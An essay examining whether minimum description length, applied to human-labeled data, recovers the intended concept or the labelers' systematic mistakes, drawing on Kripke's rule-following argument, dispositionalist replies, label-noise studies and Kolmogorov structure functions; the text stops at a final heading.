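# Does the simplest fit to labeled usage capture the concept or the labelers' mistakes?

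## What is being fitted, and what would count as a mistake?

Inferring a concept from usage means working out what someone means by a word, or what a category covers, from a finite number of cases in which they applied it or declined to apply it. Philosophers of language study this problem because a speaker's past uses are the most obvious evidence of what the speaker means. Machine learning researchers face it whenever they train a program on human judgments. In both fields the evidence is imperfect because people sometimes apply a word to the wrong thing.

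One proposal for handling imperfect usage is to find the simplest rule that fits most of the uses, then treat that rule as the concept and the uses it misses as mistakes. The principle of minimum description length makes this precise by measuring simplicity as the number of bits needed to write something down. One doubt about the proposal comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who objected that people are disposed to err, so we cannot simply equate what they would say with what they mean. Another is that the simplest predictor of human judgments may be a model of the people who make them, including their errors.

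A *label* is a recorded judgment of whether a word or category applies to a case, and the *labeler* is the person or group who made it. The *intended concept* is what the labeler meant to track, and the labeler's own labels can be right or wrong by that standard. A *rule* is anything that gives a verdict on a case, and it *fits* a label when its verdict agrees with the label. A rule's fit is the percentage of labels it agrees with, so a rule that agrees with 970 out of 1,000 labels has a fit of 97%.

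For a case *x*, let *y(x)* be the label, *r(x)* the verdict of a proposed rule, and *c(x)* the verdict of the intended concept. Fit is the agreement between *r* and *y*, while a mistake is a case where *y* differs from *c*. The data contain only the cases and *y*, so we can't identify the mistakes by counting how often *r* agrees with *y*.

### Thirty wrong labels

Henry Jackman's *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* describes a speaker who is disposed to call a poorly lit raccoon in the distance a "cat". Suppose such a speaker labels 1,000 animals "cat" or "not cat" and gets 30 wrong.

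In version A the 30 errors are scattered. The labeler marks a tabby "not cat" because a finger slips, a fox "cat" near the end of a long afternoon, and a rabbit "cat" for no identifiable reason. Nothing about the animals or the viewing conditions distinguishes these 30 from the other 970.

In version B, all 30 errors are raccoons seen in poor light. The labeler always marks a raccoon "cat" in poor light and correctly marks it "not cat" in good light.

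The errors in version A are *random*, meaning that the shortest way to describe which labels are wrong is to list all 30. The errors in version B are *patterned*, because a short rule, "raccoon, poor light", picks out all 30 and would also predict further errors.

Statisticians similarly distinguish kinds of label noise. As *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) explains, the simplest model flips every label with the same probability. In class-conditional noise, the probability depends on the true category, so a labeler might miss one cat in ten but never label another animal a cat. In instance-dependent noise, it can also vary with the individual case, as version B requires. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) uses a parallel scheme from research on missing data, in which noise occurs completely at random, at random,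 or not at random, but cautions that this split is not universally accepted.

The statistical classes do not correspond exactly to random and patterned error, because they are defined by what the probability of an error depends on, not by whether a short rule can identify the wrong labels. For the labeler who misses one cat in ten, a short rule can describe the direction of the errors, since they are all missed cats, but no short rule identifies which cats are missed. Errors can also depend on fine details of an image in such a complicated way that a list of the mislabeled images would be shorter than any rule for identifying them.

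Real labels contain errors of both sorts, and overall accuracy does not show the proportion of each. The example's error rate is ordinary. The University of Michigan's *Can you tell a marten from a fisher?* reports that volunteers who identified Michigan wildlife in photographs were 97% accurate overall, which is 30 errors in 1,000. They had some difficulty with rare animals and with look-alikes such as coyotes and gray wolves.

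In *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*, Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016) took the most popular answer for each of 1.51 million images from automatic cameras in Serengeti National Park, classified by more than 28,000 volunteers. On a random sample of 3,829 images that experts had also examined, the popular answer matched the expert one 97.9% of the time, but accuracy varied widely by species. The popular answer was right for every giraffe and hippopotamus, for 70% of the images it assigned to jackals, and for half of those it assigned to aardwolves, a small relative of the hyena. Confusions were concentrated among species of similar size, shape and color.

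Sometimes one kind of mistake accounts for most of a category's labels. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 specialists to check 13,450 wildlife images from ImageNet, a collection that researchers have long used to train and test image-recognition programs. About 12% of the labels were wrong. Among the images labeled "crane", 22% showed herons and egrets. Of the 50 images labeled "black-footed ferret", an endangered American species, 48 were mislabeled, and almost all of those showed domestic ferrets indoors. The ferret labels are a difficulty for any proposal that takes the concept to be whatever fits most of the uses, because most of them are wrong.

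### Three rules for the same labels

Someone who has the 1,000 animal labels and wants a rule behind them might arrive at any of three things.

One rule is the intended concept, which applies the label "cat" to cats. It matches 970 of the labels in either version, all but the 30 wrong ones.

Another candidate rule is the concept with the labeler's errors built in. In version B, this rule applies "cat" to cats and to raccoons in poor light, and it agrees with all 1,000 labels. Jackman notes a sense of "going on in the same way" that would favor it, since someone who has always called poorly lit raccoons cats would, in that sense, go on in the same way by calling the next one a cat. In version A, there is no such clause to add. The rule can include only an error rate of about 3 labels in 100, which gives no reason to classify any particular animal differently, so its best guess always matches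 the intended concept.

The last is a table with 1,000 rows that lists each animal beside its label. It reproduces every label in both versions because it stores them all.

| What the rule captures | Labels matched, version A | Labels matched, version B | A new raccoon at dusk, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended concept | 970 | 970 | "not cat" |
| The concept with the errors built in | 970, with about 3 in 100 expected to be wrong | 1,000 | "cat" |
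| A bare record of the labels | 1,000 | 1,000 | no entry |

So the three agree on 970 cases out of 1,000, and a person who spot-checked a few dozen might never notice a difference. They differ on new animals. For a tabby on a sunny wall, the intended concept and the rule with the errors built in both yield "cat", while the record has no row for it. For a raccoon at dusk in version B, the intended concept yields "not cat", while the rule with the errors built in yields "cat". The record can cover new animals if we add an instruction, such as to copy the label of the most similar animal in the table. It would then probably label the dusk raccoon "cat", because the raccoon's nearest neighbors in the table are the 30 mislabeled raccoons.

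How much the disagreement matters depends on which cases come next. In another 1,000 animals drawn from the same mixture, the two rules would differ on about 30. If the pictures came from a camera beside dustbins that raccoons visit every night and few cats visit, the rules could differ on nearly every picture. A 97% fit on the original set therefore doesn't guarantee a 97% fit on a different mixture.

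Testing on held-back labels, the usual check in machine learning, doesn't help either, because those labels come from the same labeler. In version B, if the same person labeled a fresh batch of 1,000 animals from the same mixture, the rule with the errors built in would match all of the labels and the intended concept would match about 970. If a zoologist labeled the same animals, the scores would be reversed. Both tests are sound, but they use different standards of correctness.

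Fit alone leaves more than three candidate rules. A rule that gives "cat" to cats, to raccoons in poor light and to every animal born after next Tuesday also matches all 1,000 labels in version B. Nobody would propose it, and the natural reason is that the last clause complicates the rule without accounting for any labels. Simplicity is a way to choose among the rules that the labels leave open. Whether it also favors the intended concept over the rule with the raccoon clause is a separate question, because the raccoon clause accounts for 30 labels.

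### The need for a standard outside the label

A label can be a mistake only by some standard other than the labels themselves. If the labels were the standard, anything the labeler marked "cat" would count as a cat, including the raccoons in version B. Several other standards are possible, and which labels are mistakes sometimes depends on which standard we use.

A label could count as a mistake when it names the wrong animal. A raccoon is still a raccoon in poor light, and a specialist with a better view can identify it. But the standard is then another human judgment. In the Serengeti study, the two researchers who settled the final answers stepped in only where an expert disagreed with the volunteers or had flagged an image as difficult. If the expert and the volunteers made the same error on an image the expert had not flagged, it would have passed as correct. Experts could not identify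 the animal in 29 of the sampled images, and because the website had no "I don't know" button, the study had to count any answer to these as wrong.

Agreement among labelers is easier to obtain. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects. They argue that agreement shows at most that a judgment is repeatable, since several people can misread a concept in the same way. Poor light can cause such shared errors. In version B, ten labelers with the same eyesight would all mislabel every dusk raccoon, so they would agree despite being wrong. In version A, ten independent labelers would rarely mislabel the same animal, and a majority vote would remove almost all of the 30 errors.

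Another standard for a mistake is whether labelers still accept their own reasoning when they review it later. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given a reason for it still accepted that reason. The four still accepted 1,712 of their 1,933 reasons. This test catches slips and misreadings, but it cannot catch a mistaken belief that the labeler still holds.

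The choice of standard can change which labels count as errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same sentence data in two ways. Ambiguous sentence pairs had about nine times the odds of error when an error meant a departure from the consensus label, but somewhat lower odds than other pairs when it meant a label that the labeler later rejected. The factor of nine needs some caution, because the researchers derived their measure of ambiguity from the pattern of labels. The reversal still shows that a person can disagree with the group on an unclear case and, on reflection, stand by the answer.

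The cat example is designed to avoid that last complication. Harvey and colleagues distinguish labels that go wrong because someone failed to follow the instructions from labels that go wrong because the instructions were unclear, the case carried too little information, the judgment depended on personal values, or the wrong sort of person was labeling. In the example, every animal either is or isn't a cat, and the labeler knows what a cat is. The dusk raccoon comes closest to a case with too little information, but its label is still false, though excusable.

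Jackman's own standard for a mistake is how the speaker otherwise uses the word. A speaker who calls a raccoon a "cat" at dusk would call it a "raccoon" from closer up or in better light, and would also agree that cats do not turn into raccoons when someone shines a light on them. Jackman counts the dusk label as a mistake because it conflicts with these more firmly settled habits. Applying this standard doesn't require a zoologist, but it does require more evidence than 1,000 labels of "cat" and "not cat", because it depends on what the speaker would say on a second look and which other sentences the speaker accepts.

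A theory of meaning has to explain how a speaker can use a word wrongly at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) uses the example of "blue". Someone who means blue by the word applies it correctly to a US postbox and incorrectly to a ripe tomato. What a speaker means by a word determines which uses are correct. The 30 labels in version B are correct if the speaker means "cat, or raccoon in poor light" and mistaken if the speaker means "cat". The sounds and circumstances are the same either way, so an account of meaning has to say what makes one description of the speaker true and the other false.

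The same choice has practical consequences for machines. People usually train a program on human labels because they have no better source. As Harvey and colleagues point out, nobody would need the labels if the true answer were available for every case. Suppose two programs learn from the labeler in version B and are scored against that labeler. A program that learned the intended concept would be marked wrong for calling the dusk raccoon "not cat", while one that learned to call it a cat would get full marks. Testers with only the labels to go by would see a higher score for the second program and could not tell that it had learned the labeler's error along with the concept.

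## Why can't a speaker's own dispositions settle which uses are mistakes?

The 1,000 labels in the cat example are a small sample of what the labeler would say about any animal, in any light and at any distance. Philosophers use the word *disposition* for how a person would respond if asked. A person can be disposed to call a particular tabby a cat without ever seeing it, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking.

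Dispositions cover far more cases than any record of use does, so they might supply the standard of correctness that the labels lack. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, shows the appeal of this idea before arguing against it. ("Kripkenstein" is a nickname for the position Kripke drew from Wittgenstein.) Suppose people use an invented word, "karatakai", for the color of a certain fruit when it is perfectly ripe, and then come across a shade none of them has seen before. Their past uses do not settle whether the word applies to it. But they were already disposed either to call the new shade "karatakai" or to refuse, and on a dispositional account of meaning, that disposition determines whether the word applies.

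### How a mistake becomes the correct use of a bent rule

Kripke discussed the dispositional account in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), with addition as his main example. On this account, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to give the sum of any two numbers when asked for it (pp. 22–23). Kripke contrasted plus with an invented function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise (p. 9). Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has given answers that fit plus and quus equally well. On the dispositional account, this person means plus if they are disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57, and quus if they are disposed to answer 5.

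Now take a person who adds column by column but never carries. Faced with 68 + 57, this person adds 8 and 7, writes down the 5 of 15 and drops the 1, then adds 6 and 5 and writes 11 in front. The answer is 115, and it will be 115 again tomorrow. Most of us would say that the person means addition and does it badly. Kripke's objection is that a dispositionalist cannot say this. The argument goes as follows:

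1. What a person means by "+" is the function that yields the answers the person is disposed to give.
2. People are disposed to give wrong answers to some addition problems.
3. For any set of answers, one to each problem, some function yields exactly those answers.
4. So a person who is disposed to answer wrongly means that other function, and every one of the answers is correct.

The argument started from the wrong answers of a person who never carries, but it implies that none of them are wrong, because the person is perfectly following a rule that treats each column separately. On two-digit numbers, that rule agrees with addition whenever the last digits add up to less than 10, as they do in 55 of the 100 possible combinations of last digits, so a few easy sums might not reveal any difference.

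A dispositionalist who replies that the person was trying to give the sum and failed is assuming that we already know which function the person means. On the dispositional account, as Kripke put it, that function "is to be read off from his dispositions" (p. 29). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* describes a speaker who answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. If the answers determine the meaning, this speaker means "one less than the sum" and has never made an error.

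The objection applies to ordinary words as well as to arithmetic. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, considers the simplest dispositional theory, on which "horse" means whatever the speaker is disposed to apply it to. On a dark enough night, the speaker is disposed to apply it to certain cows. Intuitively, that is a disposition to make a mistake, but the theory has to count "horse" as correct for those cows. The raccoons in version B of the cat example raise the same problem. If the labeler's dispositions fix the meaning of "cat", then the labeler means "cat, or raccoon in poor light", and all 1,000 labels are right.

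Even the scattered errors of version A would become correct uses, because some function fits those too. So the objection covers momentary slips as well as steady errors. The difference between them matters when dispositionalists try to repair the account, because they can explain why a slip doesn't count much more easily than why a steady error doesn't.

Kripke also objected that a person's dispositions cover only finitely many numbers, and that a fact about what someone would answer cannot justify the answer. The argument from error does not depend on either objection. It also doesn't count against the simplest-rule proposal, which does not require the rule to match every disposition.

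### Ideal conditions

An obvious repair is to count only what people would say in ideal conditions, and to ignore what they say when tired, drunk, rushed or straining to see. This seems to work in version B. The labeler calls raccoons "not cat" in good light, so if ideal conditions include good light, the dusk labels count as errors.

It is hard to explain why good light is the condition that counts. Someone who meant "cat, or raccoon in poor light" would also call a raccoon "not cat" at noon, and would be right. For that speaker, poor light is part of the word's meaning, so moving the raccoon into the sun changes whether the word applies to it, instead of helping the speaker judge whether it applied before. We treat poor light as a source of mistakes because we assume that the labeler means cat.

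Kripke anticipated the appeal to ideal conditions (pp. 27–28). He considered two ways to describe the conditions under which a person would add numbers that are in fact too large for anyone to add. If we describe the conditions physically, as a longer life and a brain with a great deal of extra matter, we have no idea what the person would answer. Kripke wrote that such changes "might lead me to go insane", or to follow a rule like quus. If we describe them as conditions in which the person carries out their intentions toward the numbers, the person will give the sum, but only because the description already includes an intention to add. The account was supposed to explain what makes that the person's intention.

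Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, thinks the circularity remains even if we leave intentions out. If agreement with the speaker's community made an answer correct, we could easily say what a speaker would answer in ideal conditions, because we would already have a standard for a good answer. The dispositionalist can't start from such a standard, because the speaker's dispositions are meant to create it.

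With sleep, silence, good light and unlimited paper and pencils, the person who never carries would still answer 115 to 68 + 57. Guardo makes the general point that such conditions can help with sums that take too long, but not with "incorrigible tendencies to make mistakes". To get 125, we would also have to assume that the person carries. But carrying is an improvement only for someone who means addition, and it would be a mistake for someone who means the column-by-column rule.

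Some philosophers have proposed counting what speakers would say if they had all the relevant information. Berg objects that we cannot pick out the relevant information without already knowing what the word means. For instance, an addition table would correct a person who never carries, but a table for the column-by-column rule would confirm their answer of 115. Which table is relevant depends on which function the person means.

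Kripke's opponents have a fair point that we can idealize without knowing everything about the ideal case. Boghossian reports the philosopher Jerry Fodor's comparison with the ideal gas laws: we can say how the volume of an ideal gas would vary with pressure without knowing everything else that would be true if molecules and containers were ideal. Similarly, we may be able to say that a speaker who survived a trip to Alpha Centauri would call the horses there "horse". Boghossian thinks Kripke needs to show why such idealizations are illegitimate and has not done so. But he also warns that some idealizations prove nothing. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but this doesn't give real tortoises the ability to win. We lack a systematic account of which idealizations are permissible, so we can't settle whether imagining that the person who never carries has learned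 to do so is like idealizing a gas or like enlarging the tortoise.

### Masks and finks

In *Rules and Powers* (1998), C. B. Martin and John Heil distinguished being disposed to give an answer from being someone who would give it when asked. If they are right, someone can be disposed to give the sum and still answer wrongly because something interferes.

*Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (Handfield and Bird, 2007), which criticizes this approach, explains the idea with a fire in a fireplace that is disposed to burn the house down if it gets too hot. If the heat sets off a sprinkler that douses the fire, the sprinkler is a *fink*, which removes a disposition just when it would otherwise have shown itself. If the heat instead brings steel plates down around the fireplace, the fire is as dangerous as before but cannot spread. The plates are a *mask* (Handfield and Bird also say "antidote"), which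 leaves a disposition in place and blocks its effect. Something can also produce the effect without the disposition. An iron pot is not fragile, but it will break when struck if a grenade with a sensitive detonator is attached to it.

Suppose someone answers "456" to 189 + 277, which is 466. On the simple view of dispositions, the person was disposed to say 456 and so meant some function that gives 456. On Martin and Heil's view, the person may have been disposed to say 466 all along. This is very plausible if a loud noise caused the slip. In that case, the noise acted like the steel plates, and the person was following the same rule before, during and after it.

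Handfield and Bird accept that such cases exist, but object that the interference often comes from inside the speaker. People lose concentration or forget to carry even in a silent room with plenty of coffee. To show why this matters, they adapt an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which a sorcerer guards a fragile glass, ready to make it unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. That glass is still fragile. But if the sorcerer enchants the glass itself, so that a blow would change its structure and prevent it from breaking, it seems wrong to call it fragile. Similarly, someone who can't digest milk is still lactose intolerant when they mix the missing enzyme into a milkshake, but nobody would say that a person whose body makes the enzyme has an intolerance that the enzyme permanently masks.

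Handfield and Bird concede, following Michael Fara, that a temporary internal factor can mask a disposition. A person who adds badly while drunk may keep the disposition to add. But if a permanent weakness of memory makes a speaker answer "456", they conclude that the speaker lacks the disposition to give 466.

If we insist that the speaker is still disposed to add, we must accept that the speaker is also disposed to answer 456. Being disposed to give a function's values would then not be enough for meaning that function, because otherwise this speaker would mean both plus and a bent function that gives 456. We would need a reason to say which disposition fixes the meaning, and Handfield and Bird call this the *privileging problem*. Martin and Heil might locate the real adding in one part of the brain, much as a pocket calculator's processor does the adding while its memory and display limit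 what it can handle. But then we need a reason to choose the processor alone rather than the processor together with the memory. Handfield and Bird do not claim that no reason exists, and they think psychologists or an evolutionary account might someday provide one.

Their example also shows that a permanent cause can produce errors with no pattern. Adding 189 and 277 requires two carries. The person who answers 456 has dropped one of them, whereas someone who never carried would answer 356. Someone with a permanently poor memory may drop some carries and keep others, so their errors can be random.

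Masking best explains a mistake when the speaker has the right disposition and something temporary interferes with it. The person who never carries may not have that disposition. If they once learned to carry and neglect it only when hurried, the hurry could be a mask. If they never learned, they would not answer 125 even without the interference.

### Warren's three conditions

Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (*Noûs*, 2020) sets conditions, without using the notion of a right answer, on the dispositions that determine meaning. As Guardo and Berg summarize it, a speaker means addition by "+" if the speaker's dispositions to give the sum meet three conditions. They must hold in *normal* situations, where nothing inside or outside the speaker interferes with their general cognitive functioning. They must be *general*, meaning that the speaker gives the sum in the overwhelming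 majority of such situations. And they must be *stable*, meaning that the proportion of other answers shrinks toward zero as the speaker checks and rechecks.

Warren's account can handle long sums because it combines a speaker's dispositions for the separate steps, even if the speaker would never finish the whole calculation. If a speaker forgets to carry the 1 in the 17th step, Warren can call this a mistake in adding, because in normal situations the speaker has a stable and general disposition to carry at that step. This is a good treatment of slips because it does not require every slip to have an outside cause, and it explains why rechecking a sum is a sensible way to find out what one should have said.

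To explain which factors interfere, Warren appeals to the circumstances in which our cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. Berg notes that this would explain why oxygen does not count as an interference, though he questions how persuasive the explanation is. Poor light is harder to explain this way, because dusk has existed for as long as eyes have. Warren's account therefore needs something besides evolutionary history to explain why dusk counts as abnormal when oxygen does not.

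Berg assumes for the sake of argument that a dark, foggy night is not normal, and asks what a speaker means by "horses" when calling some cows that on such a night. If the answer depends on what the speaker would say in a normal situation, he argues, Warren is appealing to ideal conditions again, with the same circularity. That doesn't seem to follow, because Warren could say that a speaker's responses in normal situations fix a standing meaning, which still applies on the foggy night. This is circular only if we can't say what is normal without mentioning correct use.

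Berg's case of elms and beeches is more damaging, because the mistake doesn't depend on fog. A speaker who can't tell the two trees apart consistently calls both "elm", even in daylight and however often they check. The speaker agrees that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them. We would say that the speaker misapplies the word to beeches, but on Warren's conditions the speaker means "elm or beech" and makes no mistake. The same problem arises with the person who never carries. Their dispositions are general, stable and present in a healthy, rested adult. Taking the dispositions step by step doesn't help, because leaving out the carry is one of the steps. On Warren's account, this person means the column-by-column rule by "+", and their answer of 115 is correct.

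Warren admits that some interfering factors "may have slipped through the net" of his conditions, and he thinks a class of situations in which error is impossible is too much to hope for. Berg thinks this admission is fatal. If a speaker makes a mistake while meeting all three conditions, it must be a mistake by some standard, but the dispositions that meet the conditions were supposed to be the standard. Warren might answer that a theory can be roughly right and still misplace a few cases. That would be reasonable if the task were to predict what people mean, but Kripke asked what makes an answer a mistake, and Warren has no reply for the leftover cases.

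Berg also constructs a bent rule that passes the test of stability. Under this rule, the correct answer to 68 + 57 is 5 on a speaker's prime-numbered attempts and 125 on all others. A speaker who always says 125 departs from the rule only on the prime-numbered attempts, which make up 168 of the first 1,000 attempts and about 78,500 of the first million. Their share shrinks toward zero, which is all that stability requires. Requiring a faster decline would not help for long, because we could replace the primes with a sparser series, such as the powers of ten.

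Guardo's criticism would apply even if Warren's conditions sorted every case as we wish. Dispositionalists agree that people also have dispositions to give wrong answers, for instance when drunk or overtired. Guardo asks why the dispositions that meet Warren's conditions should determine what is correct and the others should not. Replying that they give the right answers assumes what the theory is meant to explain, which is what makes an answer right. Replying that they match what we already take "+" to mean shows only that the theory avoids an absurd result. Guardo calls this the Privilege Argument. Handfield and Bird raise a similar problem, but they set a disposition to add against one that prevents it from showing, such as the disposition to die before finishing the sum. Guardo instead compares dispositions to give different answers to the same question.

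The argument is especially strong when a speaker's answers to single steps conflict with their answers to whole calculations. A speaker might do every step correctly when asked for it alone, but always drop a carry late in a long sum. Warren can say that the steps fix the meaning, so the dropped carry is a mistake even though it is lasting and systematic. But Guardo compares having the dispositions for the separate steps to buying the bricks for a house rather than the house itself. The speaker is disposed to give the wrong total, and the right total is supported only by dispositions for separate steps that the speaker never puts together. Guardo sees no reason why these should outweigh the speaker's disposition for the whole sum.

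### Changing what the disposition is a disposition to do

In *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, Arvid Båve agrees with Kripke that error refutes the claim that meaning addition is being disposed to give sums. He points out that nobody would suppose a person must be able to tell whether any given number is prime in order to mean *prime* by "prime". He proposes instead that meaning something consists in a disposition to accept something simple and obvious, which we could regard as a definition.

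Båve's worked example is the concept *and*. Roughly, a person has this concept if they have some concept that combines two claims, and they would immediately infer each claim from the combination and the combination from the two claims. They need only do this when they are considering the inference and have no motivating reason against it. The condition about reasons allows for people whose philosophical theories make them reject an inference that others find obvious. To allow for failures with no psychological explanation, such as a neuron that does not fire, Båve requires only that the person would draw the inferences sufficiently often. A person can therefore have the concept *and* while reasoning very badly with it in complicated arguments.

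For "+", he mentions in passing a possible basic inference about combining groups: if one group has *m* members, another has *n*, and nothing belongs to both, then together they have *m* + *n* members. Suppose the person who never carries accepts this inference. Shown 68 red marbles and 57 blue ones, the person agrees that there are 68 + 57 marbles, calculates 115, and then counts 125. The person's use of "+" is tied to counting, so the miscalculation is a mistake by a standard that the person accepts. The other repairs don't give this result for someone who has never learned to carry.

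Båve works out the account only for *and*, and for addition he just offers a suggestion. The account also depends on choosing inferences so easy that people rarely get them wrong. If a speaker consistently got one wrong, we would have to say that the speaker had a different concept, just as Kripke's argument leads a simple dispositionalist to say about a speaker who habitually writes 115. Guardo's demand for a justification also applies to Båve, who has to explain why the inference about counting fixes the meaning of "+" and the habit of writing 115 does not. He can reply that the inference is obvious and close to a definition, while a column procedure is only a technique for finding the answer.

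Words like "cat" are harder to account for, because they have no obvious counterpart to that inference. For *horse*, Båve suggests a disposition to apply the concept in response to perceptions grouped by their similarity to how horses look. Someone can then have the concept and still apply it to things that aren't horses, so the suggestion leaves room for error. But the labeler calls a raccoon at dusk a cat because it looks like one. The perceptions that would show that the labeler has the concept *cat* also produce the 30 wrong labels, and the suggestion does not explain why the word applies to cats rather than to anything that looks like a cat.

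## How does minimum description length decide which labels to call errors?

The repairs to the dispositional account are all attempts to decide in advance which of a speaker's answers are authoritative. Minimum description length (MDL) doesn't require that decision. We take every label, right or wrong, look for the shortest description of them all, and treat the labels that depart from the rule in that description as errors.

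Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, credit the principle mostly to Jorma Rissanen, who published his first version in 1978. On that version, the best rule *H* for some data *D* is the one with the smallest value of

*L(H)* + *L(D | H)*

Here *L(H)* is the number of bits needed to write down the rule, and *L(D | H)* is the number needed to write down the data for a reader who already has the rule. People call this a *two-part code* because the message has these two parts. For example, if two people have the same 1,000 pictures of animals but only one has the labels, that person can send the other a rule and a list of the pictures whose recorded label differs from the label the rule gives.

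This list of corrections is the *exception list*. Suppose there are *n* yes-or-no labels and the rule misses *k* of them. The sender first states *k*, which could be any of the *n* + 1 numbers from 0 to *n*, and then states which *k* labels they are. Since there are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* items from *n*, the cost is

*L(D | H)* = log₂(*n* + 1) + log₂ C(*n*, *k*)

Grünwald and Vitányi describe a series of coin tosses the same way, by giving the number of heads and then the position of the actual series in a list of all series with that many heads.

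### Thirty scattered errors

In version A of the cat example, the labeler makes 30 errors in 1,000 labels, with no pattern to them. Suppose the rule "cat" takes 100 bits to write. That figure is only illustrative, but the others follow from the formula. Stating the number of exceptions takes about 10 bits and identifying them takes about 191, so the whole message takes about 301 bits. Sending the labels without a rule, at one bit each, would take 1,000 bits.

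| What we write down | Rule | Count of exceptions | Exceptions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bare labels | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A cruder rule that misses 100 labels | 60 | 10 | 464 | 534 |
| "Cat" | 100 | 10 | 191 | 301 |
| "Cat", with a clause for one mislabeled tabby | 110 | 10 | 186 | 306 |
| "Cat", with a clause for each of the 30 errors | 400 | 10 | 0 | 410 |

The cruder rule is 40 bits shorter, but it lengthens the exception list by far more than that. Adding clauses to the rule to cover the errors doesn't help either. Removing the tabby that the labeler accidentally marked "not cat" shortens the exception list by about 5 bits, but a clause that covers it has to identify one animal among 1,000, which takes at least 10 bits. Thirty such clauses would take at least 300 bits, against 191 for the list. The list is shorter because it identifies the errors as a set, while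 separate clauses also encode their order, which is irrelevant.

A cleverer clause is very unlikely to shorten the message. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that short programs are scarce, so at most one in 2^*m* of the possible exception lists has a description *m* bits shorter than its position in the full list. If the 30 errors fell at random, the chance that any program could save 10 bits on them is below one in 1,000. So MDL handles scattered errors well, since the shortest message keeps the rule "cat" and lists exactly the 30 wrong labels as exceptions.

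The method needs enough labels. If we had only the first 100, three of them wrong, the rule and its exceptions would take about 124 bits, while the labels alone would take 100. The shortest message would then contain no rule, so no label could count as an exception. With these code lengths, the rule "cat" starts to shorten the message at around 130 labels.

### Two hairless cats

The rule in version A happened to match the intended concept exactly, but a short rule may only approximate it. Suppose the 100-bit rule describes cats partly by their fur, and the labeler makes no mistakes. If two of the 1,000 pictures show hairless cats, the labeler marks both "cat", but the rule classifies them as "not cat".

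Listing two exceptions among 1,000 labels takes about 19 bits. If a clause covering hairless cats takes 40 bits, the whole message is 129 bits with the list and 150 with the clause, so the shortest message leaves the hairless cats as exceptions. If we read the exception list as a list of mistakes, we count two correct labels as errors.

The result depends on how many hairless cats are in the data. Listing four as exceptions takes about 35 bits and listing five takes about 43, so adding the clause shortens the total description once there are five. If the list already contains 30 scattered errors from a careless labeler, each further exception adds only about 5 bits, and the clause doesn't shorten the description until there are nine hairless cats. So a labeler's random slips on other animals can change whether we call a correct label a mistake.

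More labels would fix this for any kind of case that keeps turning up at a steady rate. With the same proportion of hairless cats, 10,000 labels would include 20 of them, and listing 20 exceptions would take about 205 bits, while the clause would still take 40. But more labels can also make a clause for errors that follow a pattern shorter than a list of those errors. More labels don't help with a kind of case that turns up once or twice in a lifetime of use. People know that their word applies to some such cases, but the simplest rule for their labels would count those correct labels as errors.

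### What the rule leaves uncompressed

In this code, an "error" is a label that the rule did not help us write down more briefly, which doesn't settle whether the label is false. *Kolmogorov's structure function*, which the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed in the 1970s, shows the division between what a rule captures and what it leaves over.

Grünwald and Vitányi explain it with sets. For a string of labels *x*, a model is any set *S* of strings that includes *x*, such as all the strings that differ from the verdicts of "cat" in exactly 30 places. We can pin down *x* by describing the set and then giving the position of *x* within it, which takes log₂|*S*| bits. Write *K(S)* for the length of the shortest computer program that lists the set. The structure function is

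*h*ₓ(α) = min { log₂|*S*| : *S* contains *x* and *K(S)* ≤ α }

In words, it gives the smallest number of bits left over when we may spend at most α bits on the model.

In version A, a model limited to about 10 bits can describe only the set of all strings of 1,000 labels, and picking out the actual string from that set takes the full 1,000 bits. With a limit of about 110 bits, the model can state the rule "cat" and the number of exceptions, which leaves 191 bits. After that, each extra bit allowed in the model reduces the remainder by at most one bit, because the rest is random. At about 301 bits, the set contains only the string itself, and no bits remain. The curve of remaining bits against model size therefore bends at about 110 bits, and Grünwald and Vitányi treat the model at the bend as the one that holds the structure in the data.

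The bend matters because total length alone can't locate it. The message at the bend takes 301 bits, and so does a program that prints all 1,000 labels, including the errors. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that an idealized version of MDL may select either, and that to get the rule without the noise, we must also require the smallest sufficient model.

The leftovers in this scheme aren't necessarily false either. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* illustrates the split with data described by the laws of gravity together with the particular settings of an observation. The laws are the "meaningful" information and the settings are "accidental", but the settings are true facts that the laws don't determine. The two hairless cats are accidental in the same sense.

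The split also needs some limit on what counts as a model. Without one, we could use the set of all strings that some program of up to 301 bits prints within a given time. With a suitable time limit, that set has a very short description, and specifying the labels' position in it takes about 301 bits. The total is nearly as short as before, but the rule about cats is now in the part meant for noise. Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, proves that the structure function is flat for every string that has little information in common with the halting sequence, an uncomputable record of which programs eventually stop. He concludes that two-part codes need restrictions on their models, as practical MDL already imposes. All the lengths also depend on the chosen language. Changing from one general-purpose programming language to another shifts them by at most a fixed constant,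 but that constant could easily exceed the 21 bits that decided the case of the hairless cats.

### The shortest rule that fits every label

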